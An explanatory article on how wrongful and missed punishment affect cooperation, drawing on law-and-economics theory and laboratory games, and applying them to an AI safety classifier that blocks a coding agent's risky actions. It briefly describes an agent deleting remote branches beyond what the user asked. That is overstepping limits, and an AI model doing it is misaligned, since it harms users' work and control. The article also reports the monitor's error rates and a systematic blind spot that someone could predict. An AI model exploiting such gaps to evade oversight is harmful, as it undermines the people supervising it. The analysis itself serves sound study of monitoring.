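# Wrongful and missed punishment: how each kind of enforcement error affects cooperation, among people and under automated AI monitors

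## The two enforcement errors and how they are studied

An enforcement error is a mismatch between what someone did and the penalty that follows. Wrongful punishment penalizes someone who followed the rule, and missed punishment lets someone who broke it go unpunished. Economists first studied these errors in courts and policing. In Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, a would-be offender weighs the gain from an offence against the expected penalty, and later writers added the chance that the court gets the case wrong. Since about 2009, experimenters have studied the same problem in games that volunteers play for real money. It now also arises in software that monitors AI systems and blocks some of their actions.

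### A monitor that errs both ways

Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, is an agent, meaning a language model that can run commands and change files on a computer. In its original setting, it asks the user to approve each risky step. In "auto mode", a second model, called a classifier, makes that decision instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example of what the classifier is meant to stop. A user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project's code), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies.

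Anthropic measured both errors. The classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 actions from its employees' real use of the tool. It let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. To put both figures in one table, we also need to know how often agents overstep. The table assumes one action in ten, which was chosen for easy arithmetic and is almost certainly too high for ordinary use.

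| 1,000 actions | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the rule | 83 | 17 (missed punishment) | 100 |
| Complied | 4 (wrongful punishment) | 896 | 900 |
| Total | 87 | 913 | 1,000 |

The table gives three quantities. The wrongful-punishment rate, *a*, is the probability that a complier is punished, here 4 out of 900, or about 0.4 per cent. The missed-punishment rate, *b*, is the probability that a violator is not punished, here 17 out of 100. The base rate is the share of all actions that break the rule, here 100 out of 1,000.

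The share of blocks that are mistaken, here 4 out of 87 or about 5 per cent, is easily confused with *a*, but it depends heavily on the base rate. If only one action in a hundred broke the rule, the same classifier would block about eight violations and still about four harmless actions, so a third of its blocks would be wrong. At one violation in a thousand, more than four-fifths would be wrong. The base rate doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to comply, because *a* and *b* determine the chance of punishment for either choice. But someone who sees only the blocks, such as a user whose agent keeps stopping, may reasonably conclude that the monitor is hopeless even when *a* is tiny.

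Both measured rates are less certain than they look. The 17 per cent comes from only 52 cases, so one different result would change it by almost two percentage points. A missed-punishment rate also depends on which violations are used to test the monitor. The same system missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data out. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several subscription plans would use the classifier from 14 August. It also reports a test in which the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 plainly dangerous commands and so missed 11 per cent.

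### Trading one error for the other

Many automated monitors score each output or action and step in when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also more innocent actions. Auto mode makes a similar trade-off with two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err on the side of blocking, checks every action that reaches the classifier, and a slower step then reasons about the actions the filter flagged. The filter alone would block 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and miss 6.6 per cent of overreaching ones. Adding the slower step cuts wrongful blocks to 0.4 per cent but raises misses to 17 per cent.

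Courts face the same choice when they decide how much proof a conviction needs. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014) point out in *Judicial Error and Cooperation* that a laxer standard of evidence convicts more innocent people and lets fewer guilty ones escape. But better forensic technology can lower both error rates at once, as Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) note in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*. A more accurate classifier would do the same. Money spent on enforcement can therefore reduce one error while increasing the other, or reduce both.

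### A warning about names

Engineers call wrongful punishment a false positive or a false alarm, and missed punishment a false negative or a miss. These terms are clear, but the literature uses "type I" and "type II" in opposite senses. Most of the experimental papers call punishing the innocent a type I error and letting the guilty go a type II error. This follows statistics, where a type I error means rejecting a true null hypothesis. In a trial the null hypothesis is innocence, so convicting an innocent person is a type I error. But Markussen and colleagues note that Harris (1970), Png (1986) and Polinsky and Shavell (2000) use the terms the other way round. These are standard references in the economics of law, so anyone who reads them alongside the experiments has to check the definitions first. In *law, public enforcement of*, a dictionary survey of the field, Polinsky and Shavell (2008)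 instead write of mistaken acquittal and mistaken conviction.

### Why experimenters use games

The two errors are hard to study using crime statistics. If convictions rise, the cause may be more crime, more convictions of innocent people or fewer acquittals of guilty ones, and Rizzolli and Stanca observe that the totals do not separate these causes. In a laboratory, the experimenter can set each error rate directly and knows who complied, because the software records every choice. However, the setting is artificial. Markussen and colleagues concede that their game is a very stylised picture of crime, but defend it by arguing that many offences, like free riding in the game, harm a whole group rather than a single victim.

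They use the public goods game. Five players each receive 20 points and privately decide how many to keep and how many to put into a common pot. Every point in the pot returns 0.3 points to each player, regardless of who contributed it. Contributing a point therefore produces 1.5 points for the group but only 0.3 for the contributor, who ends up 0.7 worse off. If all five contribute everything, the pot holds 100 points and each player ends with 30, compared with 20 if nobody contributes.

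So the group does best when everyone gives, but each player does best by keeping everything, whatever the others do. When the other four give all their points, a player who also gives everything earns 30 and one who keeps everything earns 44. When the other four give nothing, a player who gives everything earns 6 and one who keeps everything earns 20. Real players are less selfish than this would suggest. They give about 40 per cent of their points at first and less in later rounds.

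Now add a fine on every point a player keeps. Before any error enters, one player's earnings look like this:

| Other four players | This player | No fine | Fine of 0.6 per point kept | Fine of 0.8 per point kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give everything | Gives everything | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Give everything | Keeps everything | 44 | 32 | 28 |
| Give nothing | Gives everything | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Give nothing | Keeps everything | 20 | 8 | 4 |

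With the fine of 0.6, keeping still has an advantage of 2 points, down from 14. The fine of 0.8 makes giving more profitable, so a purely self-interested player gives everything. A fine is a deterrent sanction if it is at least 0.7, the amount a player loses by giving a point when there is no fine.

In general terms, a player who gives *c* of 20 points under a fine of *s* per point kept earns

(1 − *s*)(20 − *c*) + 0.3 × (total in the pot).

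A player who gives one more point loses 1 − *s* and gets back 0.3, so giving leaves the player no worse off when *s* is at least 0.7.

Errors occur at random. A player who is wrongly punished owes the fine on all 20 points, regardless of how many he or she gave. At the higher rate the fine is 16 points, which leaves a full contributor in a fully cooperative group with 14 points instead of 30. A player whose punishment is missed owes nothing, so someone who kept everything while the others gave ends with 44 points instead of 28.

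Rizzolli and Stanca used a theft game in which one player can take 10 euros from another. A thief who is caught keeps the money but pays a fine of 10 euros. A thief may escape the fine, and a player who took nothing may have to pay it.

Players in the theft game either comply or don't, whereas players in the public goods game can cooperate by degrees. A monitor that must either block or allow an action faces a situation closer to the theft game, though the conduct it judges often varies gradually from acceptable to unacceptable.

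### Who does the punishing

The fining schemes just described use central punishment, meaning that one authority imposes every penalty. In these schemes the authority is a program that applies the fines and errors exactly as the experimenter specified. In other experiments the central authority is a participant who reads imperfect reports and decides whom to fine. The experimenter then no longer controls how often errors occur, because a participant who distrusts the reports may punish less.

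Under peer punishment, group members punish one another at their own expense. Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, had groups of four play a public goods game with a second stage, in which a player could spend one unit of money to take three from another member. Players first saw a report of what each of the others had contributed. Depending on the treatment, the report was right always, nine times in ten, or half the time, and a false report showed a randomly chosen amount. The experimenters set the accuracy of the reports, but the amount of wrongful and missed punishment depended on how players responded to them.

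A purely selfish player would never use the second stage, because the punisher bears the whole cost while everyone in the group shares any improvement. People punish anyway, so researchers can use peer punishment, unlike a programmed fine, to test whether people hold back when they are unsure who deserves it.

### When the monitored party is an AI system

An automated monitor of AI outputs is a classifier or language model that checks what another model writes or tries to do, and flags or blocks whatever it judges to be against a rule. Auto mode is one such monitor, and in the terms above it is a central punisher. Its error rates, 0.4 and 17 per cent, are unlike those of the programmed fine or the human monitor because nobody chose them and Anthropic had to find them by testing.

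Its mistakes also differ in kind from the random errors in laboratory experiments. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. An error that recurs on the same sort of case is systematic, and anyone who notices the pattern can predict it.

The word "punishment" applies more loosely to AI monitors than to the games. A thief in the theft game keeps the 10 euros even when fined, so the fine can only work by discouraging theft beforehand. A monitor's block stops the act itself, so it would be useful even if it changed nobody's behaviour. Similarly, a wrongful block causes some lost work even if nobody reacts to it. The parallel with deterrence holds only where someone adjusts to the monitor's verdicts, and three parties might do so.

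One is a model still in training. Developers can turn a monitor's verdicts into rewards and penalties, so that the model becomes less likely to produce what the monitor flags. A wrongful flag then makes the model less likely to do something harmless, while a missed violation goes unpenalised and any reward it earned on other grounds remains.

Another is an agent already in use that is told its action was blocked. The notice does not change the agent's parameters, but it becomes part of the text the agent works from and can change its next step. In auto mode, the refusal comes with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. Anthropic says the agent usually has to retry once after a mistaken block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, control passes to the human user, or the program stops if no user is present.

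People who use the system or build products on it can reword a request or put up with the interruption, and they can often switch the check off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Those checks are mostly requests for human approval, so the figure does not measure how people react to a classifier's mistakes. It does show that users can and do opt out of checks, which players in a laboratory game cannot do.

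### Three questions

Legal writers have traditionally considered punishing the innocent worse than letting the guilty escape, and have disagreed only about how much worse. Grechenig and colleagues collect the famous ratios. William Blackstone would let ten guilty people escape before one innocent person suffered, Benjamin Franklin a hundred, and the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, citing an earlier authority, five. These ratios concern injustice rather than the effect on cooperation. In the simplest economic theory, a percentage point of either error does the same damage to cooperation. The two views could both be right, since one error can be more unjust without discouraging cooperation more.

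The laboratory results may not carry over to AI monitors, because they come largely from students who knew the rules and the odds and cared about the money. A model in training doesn't understand the odds and responds to whatever its rewards reinforce. The monitor may block a deployed agent only a few times in a session, and the agent's user may never learn how often the monitor is wrong.

An experimenter can raise the fine while holding *a* at 25 per cent, but a company running a classifier cannot hold its error rates fixed in this way. Its enforcement policy consists of the written rule, the threshold and the penalty, and changing any of them can also change the error rates. Auto mode comes with more than twenty default rules about what to block, and users can add their own. A new rule against sharing confidential files, for example, changes which actions count as violations and introduces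 new borderline cases, for which the old values of *a* and *b* may no longer hold.

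## Why simple theory predicts equal harm, and what breaks the equality

Someone deciding whether to break a rule compares two gambles. Breaking the rule brings a gain and a high chance of a fine. Following it brings no gain and, if the enforcer makes mistakes, a smaller chance of the same fine. In 1986 the economist Ivan Png worked out how wrongful and missed punishment each affect this comparison, and most later theory starts from his result.

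### The condition for compliance

Call the gain from breaking the rule *g* and the fine *f*. A violator escapes with probability *b* and so pays with probability 1 − *b*, which makes breaking the rule worth *g* − (1 − *b*)*f* on average. A complier gains nothing and pays the fine with probability *a*, for an average of −*af*. A person who cares only about average earnings therefore complies when

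−*af* > *g* − (1 − *b*)*f*,

which rearranges to

*f*(1 − *a* − *b*) > *g*.

Only the difference in payoff between keeping the rule and breaking it matters. Both errors reduce the advantage of keeping it, missed punishment by making violations more attractive and wrongful punishment by making compliance less so. *a* and *b* therefore enter the condition in the same way. Suppose the gain from breaking the rule is 10 and the fine is 20. With *a* at 10 per cent and *b* at 30 per cent, breaking the rule adds 12 to the expected fine, which exceeds the gain, so complying is the better choice. Swapping the two rates leaves the added fine at 12. Raising either rate by 11 points reduces it to 9.8, and breaking the rule becomes the better choice.

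The expression in brackets is Youden's index, *J*, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It is 1 for an enforcer who never errs and 0 for one who fines compliers as often as violators. In this theory, *J* is all an authority needs to know about its errors to predict deterrence. The authority can make up for a low *J* with a larger fine, since the fine has to exceed *g*/*J*. When *J* is 0.5, for example, the fine must be twice what an error-free enforcer would need.

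People differ in how much they would gain from an offence, so a fall in *J* leads some of them to start breaking the rule and doesn't affect the rest. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013), in *Better that ten guilty persons escape*, use this to find the standard of evidence that minimises crime, which is the one with the smallest *a* + *b*. At that standard, a slight change raises one error rate by as much as it lowers the other.

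The figures for Claude Code's auto mode show why *J* alone is not enough to choose a monitor. The fast filter alone has a *J* of about 0.85, and the full two-stage system has a *J* of about 0.83. The sample of overreaching actions is too small for that difference to mean much, but the filter alone would block about twenty times as many harmless actions as the full system.

### The same result in the public goods game

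In the game that Markussen and colleagues used, giving one more point returns *m* = 0.3 and avoids the fine *s*, for a net return of *m* + *s* − 1 when there are no errors. Now suppose that one kind of error, whichever it is, strikes with probability *p*. When it does, the extra point saves nothing, because a wrongful fine covers the whole endowment anyway and a missed one costs nothing. Giving therefore avoids the fine only with probability 1 − *p*, and the net return becomes

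*m* + (1 − *p*)*s* − 1.

| Chance of error, of either kind | Net return per point, fine of 0.8 | Net return per point, fine of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 12.5% | 0 | −0.175 |
| 25% | −0.1 | −0.25 |
| 50% | −0.3 | −0.4 |

A purely selfish player facing the higher fine should switch from giving everything to giving nothing once the chance of error passes 12.5 per cent. Under the lower fine, errors should make no difference to such a player, who gives nothing anyway. Markussen and colleagues expected real players to respond more gradually, because many people dislike free riding on others who give and are more willing to give when it costs them less. For these people, each extra percentage point of error should affect giving a little, even under the lower fine, which is too small to deter a selfish player.

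### Equal incentives, unequal costs

Both errors weaken the incentive to give by the same amount, but wrongful punishment leaves players worse off. A player who gives the whole endowment *W*, here 20 points, loses *sW* with probability *p* under wrongful punishment and nothing under missed punishment. A player who keeps everything always pays the fine under wrongful punishment, but escapes it with probability *p* under missed punishment. Average earnings are therefore *psW* lower under wrongful punishment whatever the player gives, provided the others give the same in both cases. With the fine *s* at 0.8, the difference is 4 points at an error rate of 25 per cent and 8 points at 50 per cent. A selfish player would pay up to that much to face missed punishment instead of wrongful punishment.

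Players in the game pay their fines to the experimenter, so the group loses the money. A government could spend fines on something useful, but prisons and courts would still cost money. Rizzolli and Saraceno point out that wrongful punishment adds to these costs while missed punishment saves them. Even without assuming that punishing the innocent is morally worse, they conclude that courts should demand more evidence than the amount that minimises crime.

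The equality also applies to error rates, not to numbers of cases. Suppose 950 of 1,000 people comply. Raising *a* by one percentage point punishes 9.5 more innocent people, while raising *b* by one point frees 0.5 more violators. Either change lowers *J* by 0.01. An authority that raised *b* by one point and lowered *a* by one point would therefore leave the incentive to comply unchanged, and would spare 19 innocent people for every additional violator it freed.

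Rizzolli and Stanca write that convicting one more innocent person harms deterrence as much as acquitting one more guilty one. Their algebra supports this only when compliers and violators are equally numerous. Where most people comply, each missed violator harms deterrence far more than each innocent person punished. In a group of 950 compliers and 50 violators, for example, one case changes the error rate among the violators much more than among the compliers. Blackstone's ratio is based on the number of cases, so under it, letting all 50 violators go is better than punishing five innocent people, even though letting every violator go deters nobody.

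### When the penalty hurts one side more

Png's condition assumes that the penalty is equally severe for a complier and a violator. If it isn't, a point of *a* does harm in proportion to the complier's penalty, and a point of *b* in proportion to the violator's. *Do Wrongfully Convicted Defendants Receive Higher Punishments?* (Sarel, 2020) describes how judges who doubt a defendant's guilt may convict but shorten the sentence. In American data, Sarel found that people who were later exonerated had received lighter sentences than other convicts. If innocent people face a fine of 8 and guilty people a fine of 10, an extra point of *b* does a quarter more harm than an extra point of *a*.

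A monitor that blocks actions departs further from the condition, because a blocked violator doesn't keep the gain. Suppose a permitted action is worth 10 to the person choosing, a forbidden one is worth 20, and a blocked action is worth nothing. If the monitor wrongly blocks a share *a* of permitted actions and misses a share *b* of forbidden ones, the permitted action is worth 10(1 − *a*) on average and the forbidden one 20*b*. A one-point rise in *b* therefore reduces the advantage of the permitted action by twice as much as a one-point rise in *a*.

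#### Risk aversion

Risk aversion has the opposite effect, making wrongful punishment more harmful relative to missed punishment. This assumes that each additional euro is worth less to a person than the one before. Suppose a player has 10 euros, can steal another 10, and risks a fine of 10. If the utility of money is its square root, having nothing is worth 0, having 10 euros is worth 3.16, and having 20 euros is worth 4.47.

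| Error rates | Player who complies ends with | Thief ends with | Average money gain from theft | Utility gain from theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 50%, *b* = 0 | 10 or 0, equally likely | 10 for certain | 5 | about 1.58 |
| *a* = 0, *b* = 50% | 10 for certain | 20 or 10, equally likely | 5 | about 0.65 |

Theft pays 5 euros on average in both rows, but wrongful punishment makes it more than twice as tempting as missed punishment does. An innocent player who is fined goes from 10 euros to nothing and loses 3.16 units of utility. A thief still has the stolen money when fined, so he drops only from 20 euros to 10 and loses 1.31 units.

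The asymmetry therefore depends on the thief's gain being money. Nicita and Rizzolli's *In Dubio Pro Reo* shows that it disappears when the gain is something else, such as revenge or the pleasure of driving fast. People then have the same amount of money before the fine whether or not they broke the rule, so *J* alone again determines deterrence, however risk-averse they are.

The amounts in the example are also too small for the declining value of money to matter much. Nicita and Rizzolli cite an argument by Matthew Rabin and Richard Thaler about a person who always refuses an even chance of losing 10 dollars or winning 11. If the declining value of money explained this, the same person would have to refuse an even chance of losing 100 dollars or winning any sum, which is absurd. The square-root example shows a large effect because it treats 10 euros as everything the player owns. If the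 player owned 10,000 euros instead, the two utility gains would differ by about one part in two thousand. Nicita and Rizzolli accept the argument and conclude that risk aversion matters for prison sentences, which can change a person's lifetime income, and much less for small fines. They suggest this is one reason criminal courts demand more proof than civil ones.

#### Loss aversion

Loss aversion can produce an asymmetry even when little money is at stake. Loss-averse people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who developed the idea, estimated that losses weigh about 2.25 times as much. Rizzolli and Stanca use the player's wealth before the choice as the reference point. An innocent player who is fined 10 euros ends up 10 below it, which feels as bad as gaining 22.5 euros would feel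 good. A thief who pays the same fine ends up back where he started. On these numbers, a point of *a* does 2.25 times as much damage as a point of *b*.

But the result depends on the reference point. If the thief regards the stolen 10 euros as his own as soon as he takes them, the fine is a loss for him too, and the equality returns. Markussen and colleagues find the same difficulty in the public goods game. The obvious reference point there is the endowment of 20 points, but once fines exist nobody can be sure of ending with 20, even if the enforcer never errs. They also consider a reference point of zero. With the fine of 0.8, a player who gives everything while the others give nothing receives 6 points from the pot, and a wrongful fine of 16 takes the total to −10. Under missed punishment no player can end below 4, so only wrongful punishment can produce a loss relative to zero. The theory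 doesn't specify which reference point people use, so it can't predict how large the asymmetry will be.

Nicita and Rizzolli add that people tend to give small probabilities too much weight. Wrongful punishment is usually rarer than correct punishment, so people would overweight its probability more. This requires people to know the odds, which players in a laboratory do but most people under a real monitor don't.

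### What a punishment tells people

So far this section has treated a penalty only as a cost. Many legal scholars think that people also follow rules because they take them as guidance about what is right. Rizzolli and Stanca argue that wrongful punishment damages this guidance in a way that missed punishment does not. The rule against theft still stands when a thief escapes, but an authority that fines an honest person for theft has punished the behaviour it demanded. On this view, wrongful punishment discourages compliance more than the fine alone would.

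Nicita and Rizzolli work out which emotions would have this effect. Guilt affects every violator, caught or not, so it strengthens compliance without making either error worse than the other. Shame affects everyone who is punished, innocent or guilty, and acts like a larger fine. Indignation affects only the wrongly punished, so it increases only the harm done by *a*.

The expressive argument requires people to know that the punished person had complied. That person knows, but onlookers often do not. On this basis, Isaac Ehrlich argued the opposite in 1982, that wrongful punishment could strengthen deterrence. Onlookers who mistake a wrongful conviction for a correct one may conclude that few offenders escape, and frequent punishment may also suggest to them that the authority takes the rule seriously. The effect lasts only while the mistakes stay hidden, and it does not extend to people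 who have been wrongly punished themselves.

Onlookers who know that mistakes are common may also stop thinking badly of people who have been punished. Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, argues that frequent wrongful convictions make a criminal record less meaningful, which weakens the penalty because losing other people's good opinion is part of it. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, with *a* at 1 per cent and *b* at 20 per cent, the authority punishes 40 violators and 9.5 innocent people, so about 19 per cent of those with a record are innocent. Raising *a* by one percentage point increases that share to 32 per cent, while raising *b* by one point barely changes it. When most people comply and stigma provides much of the deterrence, wrongful punishment is therefore the more harmful error.

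### Punishment for someone else's offence

All these arguments are based on the premise that complying exposes a person to wrongful punishment and that breaking the rule removes that risk. Lando (2006), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, rejects this premise for a large class of crimes. He distinguishes mistakes about the act, such as a speed camera misreading a car's speed, from mistakes about identity, such as the police misreading its number plate.

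The working-paper version, Lando (2004), under the same title, gives the example of someone thinking of robbing a bank. If he doesn't rob it, there is no robbery for a court to blame on him. A court might convict him of someone else's robbery, but the chance of this, *q*, is the same whether or not he commits one of his own. A robber expects a penalty of (1 − *b*)*f* + *qf* and an honest person expects *qf*. The difference is (1 − *b*)*f*, which doesn't depend on *q*.

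Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, reply that whenever a court convicts the wrong person, the actual offender goes free. In their example, the fine is 50 dollars and a court convicts half of all offenders, so the expected fine for an offence is 25 dollars. A 10 per cent chance of being convicted for someone else's offence adds 5 dollars to what both the honest and the guilty expect to pay, so on Lando's reasoning the difference between them stays at 25 dollars. But if these mistakes also raise the share of offenders who escape from 50 to 60 per cent, the difference falls to 20 dollars. Png's condition gives the same difference for an ordinary wrongful-punishment rate of 10 per cent.

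The reply works only if the real offender would otherwise have been caught. Lando had considered this effect and thought it small. He assumed one wrongful conviction for every ten offences, a rate he regarded as very high for serious crime, and assumed that three in ten of the real offenders would have been caught if the court had acquitted the innocent person. Ending all wrongful convictions would then raise an offender's chance of punishment by only three percentage points. He added that police who close one case move on to others, where they may catch someone else. Garoupa and Rizzolli's model instead assumes that each mistaken conviction causes one offender to go free. This gives the right totals, but an offender whom the police had no hope of finding would have escaped anyway.

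Lando's result also requires that an offender can be punished twice, once for his own crime and once for somebody else's. Garoupa and Rizzolli note that it fails if a court can convict a person of another's crime only when it has not convicted him of his own. The difference in expected penalties is then (1 − *b*)(1 − *q*)*f*, or 22.50 dollars in their example. In that case mistaken identity weakens deterrence, though by less than Png's condition implies. Nicita and Rizzolli make the related objection that if wrongful punishment never affected deterrence, the way to minimise crime would be to punish everyone without requiring evidence. But if each person can receive only one penalty, punishing everyone leaves nobody a reason to comply.

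Even if Lando is right about the individual's choice, mistaken identity harms others in a way that offenders ignore. Obidzinski and Oytana (2016), in *How does the probability of convicting the wrong person affect the standard*, observe that each crime raises everyone else's risk of being blamed for it.

Sarel reports that Lando and Murat Mungan later argued, in 2017, that missed punishment will generally have the stronger effect, partly because someone who stays innocent is less likely to face trial. Suppose that half of all offenders come to trial but only one innocent person in fifty does. An extra percentage point of mistaken acquittals at trial then adds half a point to *b*, while an extra point of mistaken convictions adds only a fiftieth of a point to *a*, so the extra point of acquittals is 25 times as damaging. Png's condition still holds for *a* and *b* as overall rates, but the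 difference matters to a court, which controls only what happens at trial.

Neither of Lando's arguments applies strongly to a monitor like auto mode. It evaluates the actions of an agent it can identify, so almost all its errors are mistakes about the act rather than about who did it. It also applies the same check to all compliant and forbidden actions that reach it, which removes most of the difference that a police investigation creates between innocent and guilty people.

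### More than two choices

In Png's condition people have two options, but real rules often leave them more. A driver can go a little over the speed limit, exactly at it or well below it. If cameras sometimes read too high, driving more slowly reduces the risk of a wrongful fine. Lando draws on earlier work on negligence and legal standards to argue that moderate errors can therefore make people more careful than the rule requires. When the errors are very large, measured speed has little to do with actual speed, so the driver may as well go faster. Wrongful punishment can thus increase compliance, but only if people can lower their risk of it by staying further within the rule's limit.

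People can also give up the activity. Rizzolli and Stanca cite Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's argument that judicial errors discourage people from taking part in useful activities. Suppose an activity is worth 3 to someone who follows its rules, breaking them adds another 10, and the fine is 20. If *b* is 40 per cent and *a* is zero, complying is worth 3, breaking the rules is worth 1, and staying out is worth nothing, so the person takes part and complies. If both rates are 20 per cent, *J* is still 0.6 and complying still beats breaking the rules by 2. But complying is now worth −1 and breaking the rules −3, so the person stays out.

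Wrongful punishment here discourages even people who would comply from taking part in an activity, while missed punishment does not. Whether that is a loss depends on the activity, since society may want less of a dangerous one. Compensation can offset this effect. Rizzolli and Stanca mention a model by Vincy Fon and Hans-Bernd Schäfer in which making the state liable for wrongful convictions partly offsets the effect of those convictions on deterrence. But the state can compensate only people who are later found innocent.

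## Experiments that set the two error rates separately

Theory alone cannot settle whether wrongful and missed punishment do equal harm. At least four experiments have tested this question, with differing results. Experimenters set the error rates in all four, whereas in the experiment by Dickson, Gordon and Huber a participant decided whom to fine.

### Fines for free riders in Copenhagen

Markussen and colleagues recruited 390 first-year economics students at the University of Copenhagen for their public goods game. The detailed figures come from their 2014 working paper; Markussen and colleagues report the same main findings in their 2016 article.

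The session had four phases, and the students joined a new group of five at the start of each.

- In phase 1 they played five rounds without fines.
- In phase 2 a program fined them, without error, for every point they kept. For 185 students this was the deterrent fine of 0.8 per point, and for the other 205 it was the lower fine of 0.6.
- In phase 3 the program made mistakes. Each student chose once knowing that it might fine contributors wrongly, and once knowing that it might let free riders off. The order was random, and nobody learned the result of one choice before making the other. Half the students faced a 25 per cent chance of error and half a 50 per cent chance.
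- In phase 4 the groups had a say in which error they would face.

Students who later faced the higher fine gave 24 per cent of their points on average without fines, and 86 per cent, or 17.3 points out of 20, once the fine was applied without error. The lower fine roughly doubled giving, even though a purely selfish player would still have kept everything. Only the higher fine left students with more money than they had earned without fines, because the lower fine cost them more than the extra giving brought in.

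Errors then reduced giving by between 23 and 42 per cent, depending on the fine, the kind of error and its probability. The fall was statistically significant in every condition, including those with the lower fine, where errors should make no difference to a selfish player. The students evidently gave less as giving became more expensive, rather than switching from giving everything to giving nothing when the fine stopped being a deterrent. Doubling the chance of error enlarged the fall by an estimated 2.4 points under wrongful punishment and 1.8 points under missed punishment, though the second estimate is less certain.

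Part of the fall may be due to repetition rather than errors. Giving tends to decline as people repeat this game, and no control group played the error-free version twice. Markussen and colleagues doubt that repetition alone would have caused a large drop. Repetition does not affect the comparison between the two errors, because every student made both choices in the same phase.

In that comparison, the difference between the effects of the two errors was small and not statistically significant, both overall and in three of the four combinations of fine and error rate. In the fourth, which paired the higher fine with a 50 per cent chance of error, students gave 1.7 points less under wrongful punishment than under missed punishment, a statistically significant difference. Four independent tests at the 5 per cent level would produce at least one significant result by chance almost one time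 in five. But wrongful fines are also largest and most frequent in this combination, so any effect of risk aversion or loss aversion should be easiest to detect here.

#### When flawed fines are worse than none

The students earned less under error-prone fines than in the first round, which had no fines. The difference was significant in every condition except missed punishment with the higher fine and a 50 per cent chance of error.

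Wrongful punishment did so badly because the fines took away more than cooperation could add. In the first round the students gave about 8 points each, which produces average earnings of 24 points without fines. If everyone gave everything, average earnings would rise to 30, but with the fine at 0.8 and a 50 per cent chance of error, wrongful fines would take an average of 8 points from each student, leaving 22. Under missed punishment with the same numbers, average earnings after fines are at least 24 once everyone gives at least 13.3 points.

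However, the first round is a generous benchmark, because giving fell in later rounds. Average giving over all five rounds was 24 per cent, which corresponds to earnings of only about 22 points. A group that would otherwise stop cooperating altogether has less to lose from a flawed fine.

### What the students would pay to avoid wrongful fines

The two errors had equal effects on giving, but more students considered the wrongful fine unfair than the missed one. At the end of about half the sessions, 190 students rated two cases: a player who gave all 20 points and was still fined 16, and a player who gave nothing and was not fined. For the wrongful fine, 58 per cent chose "unfair" or "very unfair", compared with 45 per cent for the missed one. About 30 per cent rated the missed fine as at least somewhat fair, compared with 18 per cent for the wrongful one.

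The students who gave these ratings were guessing how others would answer, since they earned about a dollar if their answer matched the most common one in their session. This gave them a reason to report the shared norm instead of a private opinion. Under that norm, wrongful punishment is worse than missed punishment, but the gap is modest compared with Blackstone's ratio of ten to one.

Phase 4 measured how strongly students preferred one error to the other. The computer assigned each group one of the two errors, and each member stated the most they would pay to switch to the other. Answers could range from −20 to 20 points, with a negative number meaning that the student wanted compensation for switching. The computer then drew a price at random. If the group's median answer exceeded the price, the group switched and every member paid that price. Because an answer could affect whether the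 group switched but not the price, students did best by stating what the switch was worth to them.

Markussen and colleagues compared the students' answers with what a player who cares only about average earnings would pay, which is the average cost of the extra fines. They also separately analyzed 175 students who answered at least two of three questions correctly on a test of whether people stop to check an intuitive but wrong answer.

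| Fine per point | Chance of error | Value to an income maximiser | Average answer, all students | Average answer, high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 25% | 3 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 25% | 4 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 6 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 8 | 5.5 | 6.7 |

The students clearly preferred missed punishment to wrongful punishment, and it made little difference which error their group started with. Their answers were close to an income maximiser's at the lower error rate but significantly too low by that standard at the higher rate, except among the high scorers. Markussen and colleagues conclude that the wish to earn more explains the whole preference, with no sign of a further dislike of punishing the innocent.

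That conclusion is stronger than the table supports. When the chance of error doubled, an income maximiser's answer would have doubled too, but the students' answers rose by only about 14 per cent. People who respond so weakly to the odds are probably not calculating average fines, so the close match at 25 per cent may be partly a coincidence. A student who disliked wrongful fines for their own sake but underrated the 50 per cent risk could have given the same answer as one who thought only about money. The high scorers responded more to the odds, but there were only 175 of them across four conditions, so even a sizeable extra dislike of wrongful fines could have gone undetected.

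The setting may also have hidden any such dislike. The instructions never mentioned guilt or innocence, and a mistake meant losing a few points rather than spending years in prison. The mistakes also came from a computer program, and Markussen and colleagues consider it an open question whether people react to a computer's errors as they would to a person's. The answer affects whether the result applies to courts, and whether results from courts apply to automated monitors.

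#### Choosing the error

Groups that ended up with wrongful punishment in phase 4 gave 1.3 points more than their members had given under the same error in phase 3. Groups that ended up with missed punishment gave about 0.8 points less, a marginally significant drop. As a result, giving in phase 4 was about 1.7 points higher under wrongful punishment than under missed punishment.

Markussen and colleagues suggest that the choice sends a signal. A group that pays for missed punishment seems to want free riders to have a chance of escaping, so its members expect more free riding and give less themselves. The signal must have been weak, because students never saw one another's answers and the random price helped decide the outcome. Groups with many free riders may instead have been more likely to end up with missed punishment. If so, students who named a high price for it should have given less,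 but they did not. This explanation therefore looks unlikely, though the experiment does not prove that choosing the error caused the change.

### Theft in Milan

Rizzolli and Stanca ran their theft game with 192 undergraduates at the University of Milan–Bicocca. In the instructions, they asked each student outright whether to steal 10 euros from another participant. After everyone had decided, chance determined who would be the thief and who would be the victim. Nobody learned any results until the end.

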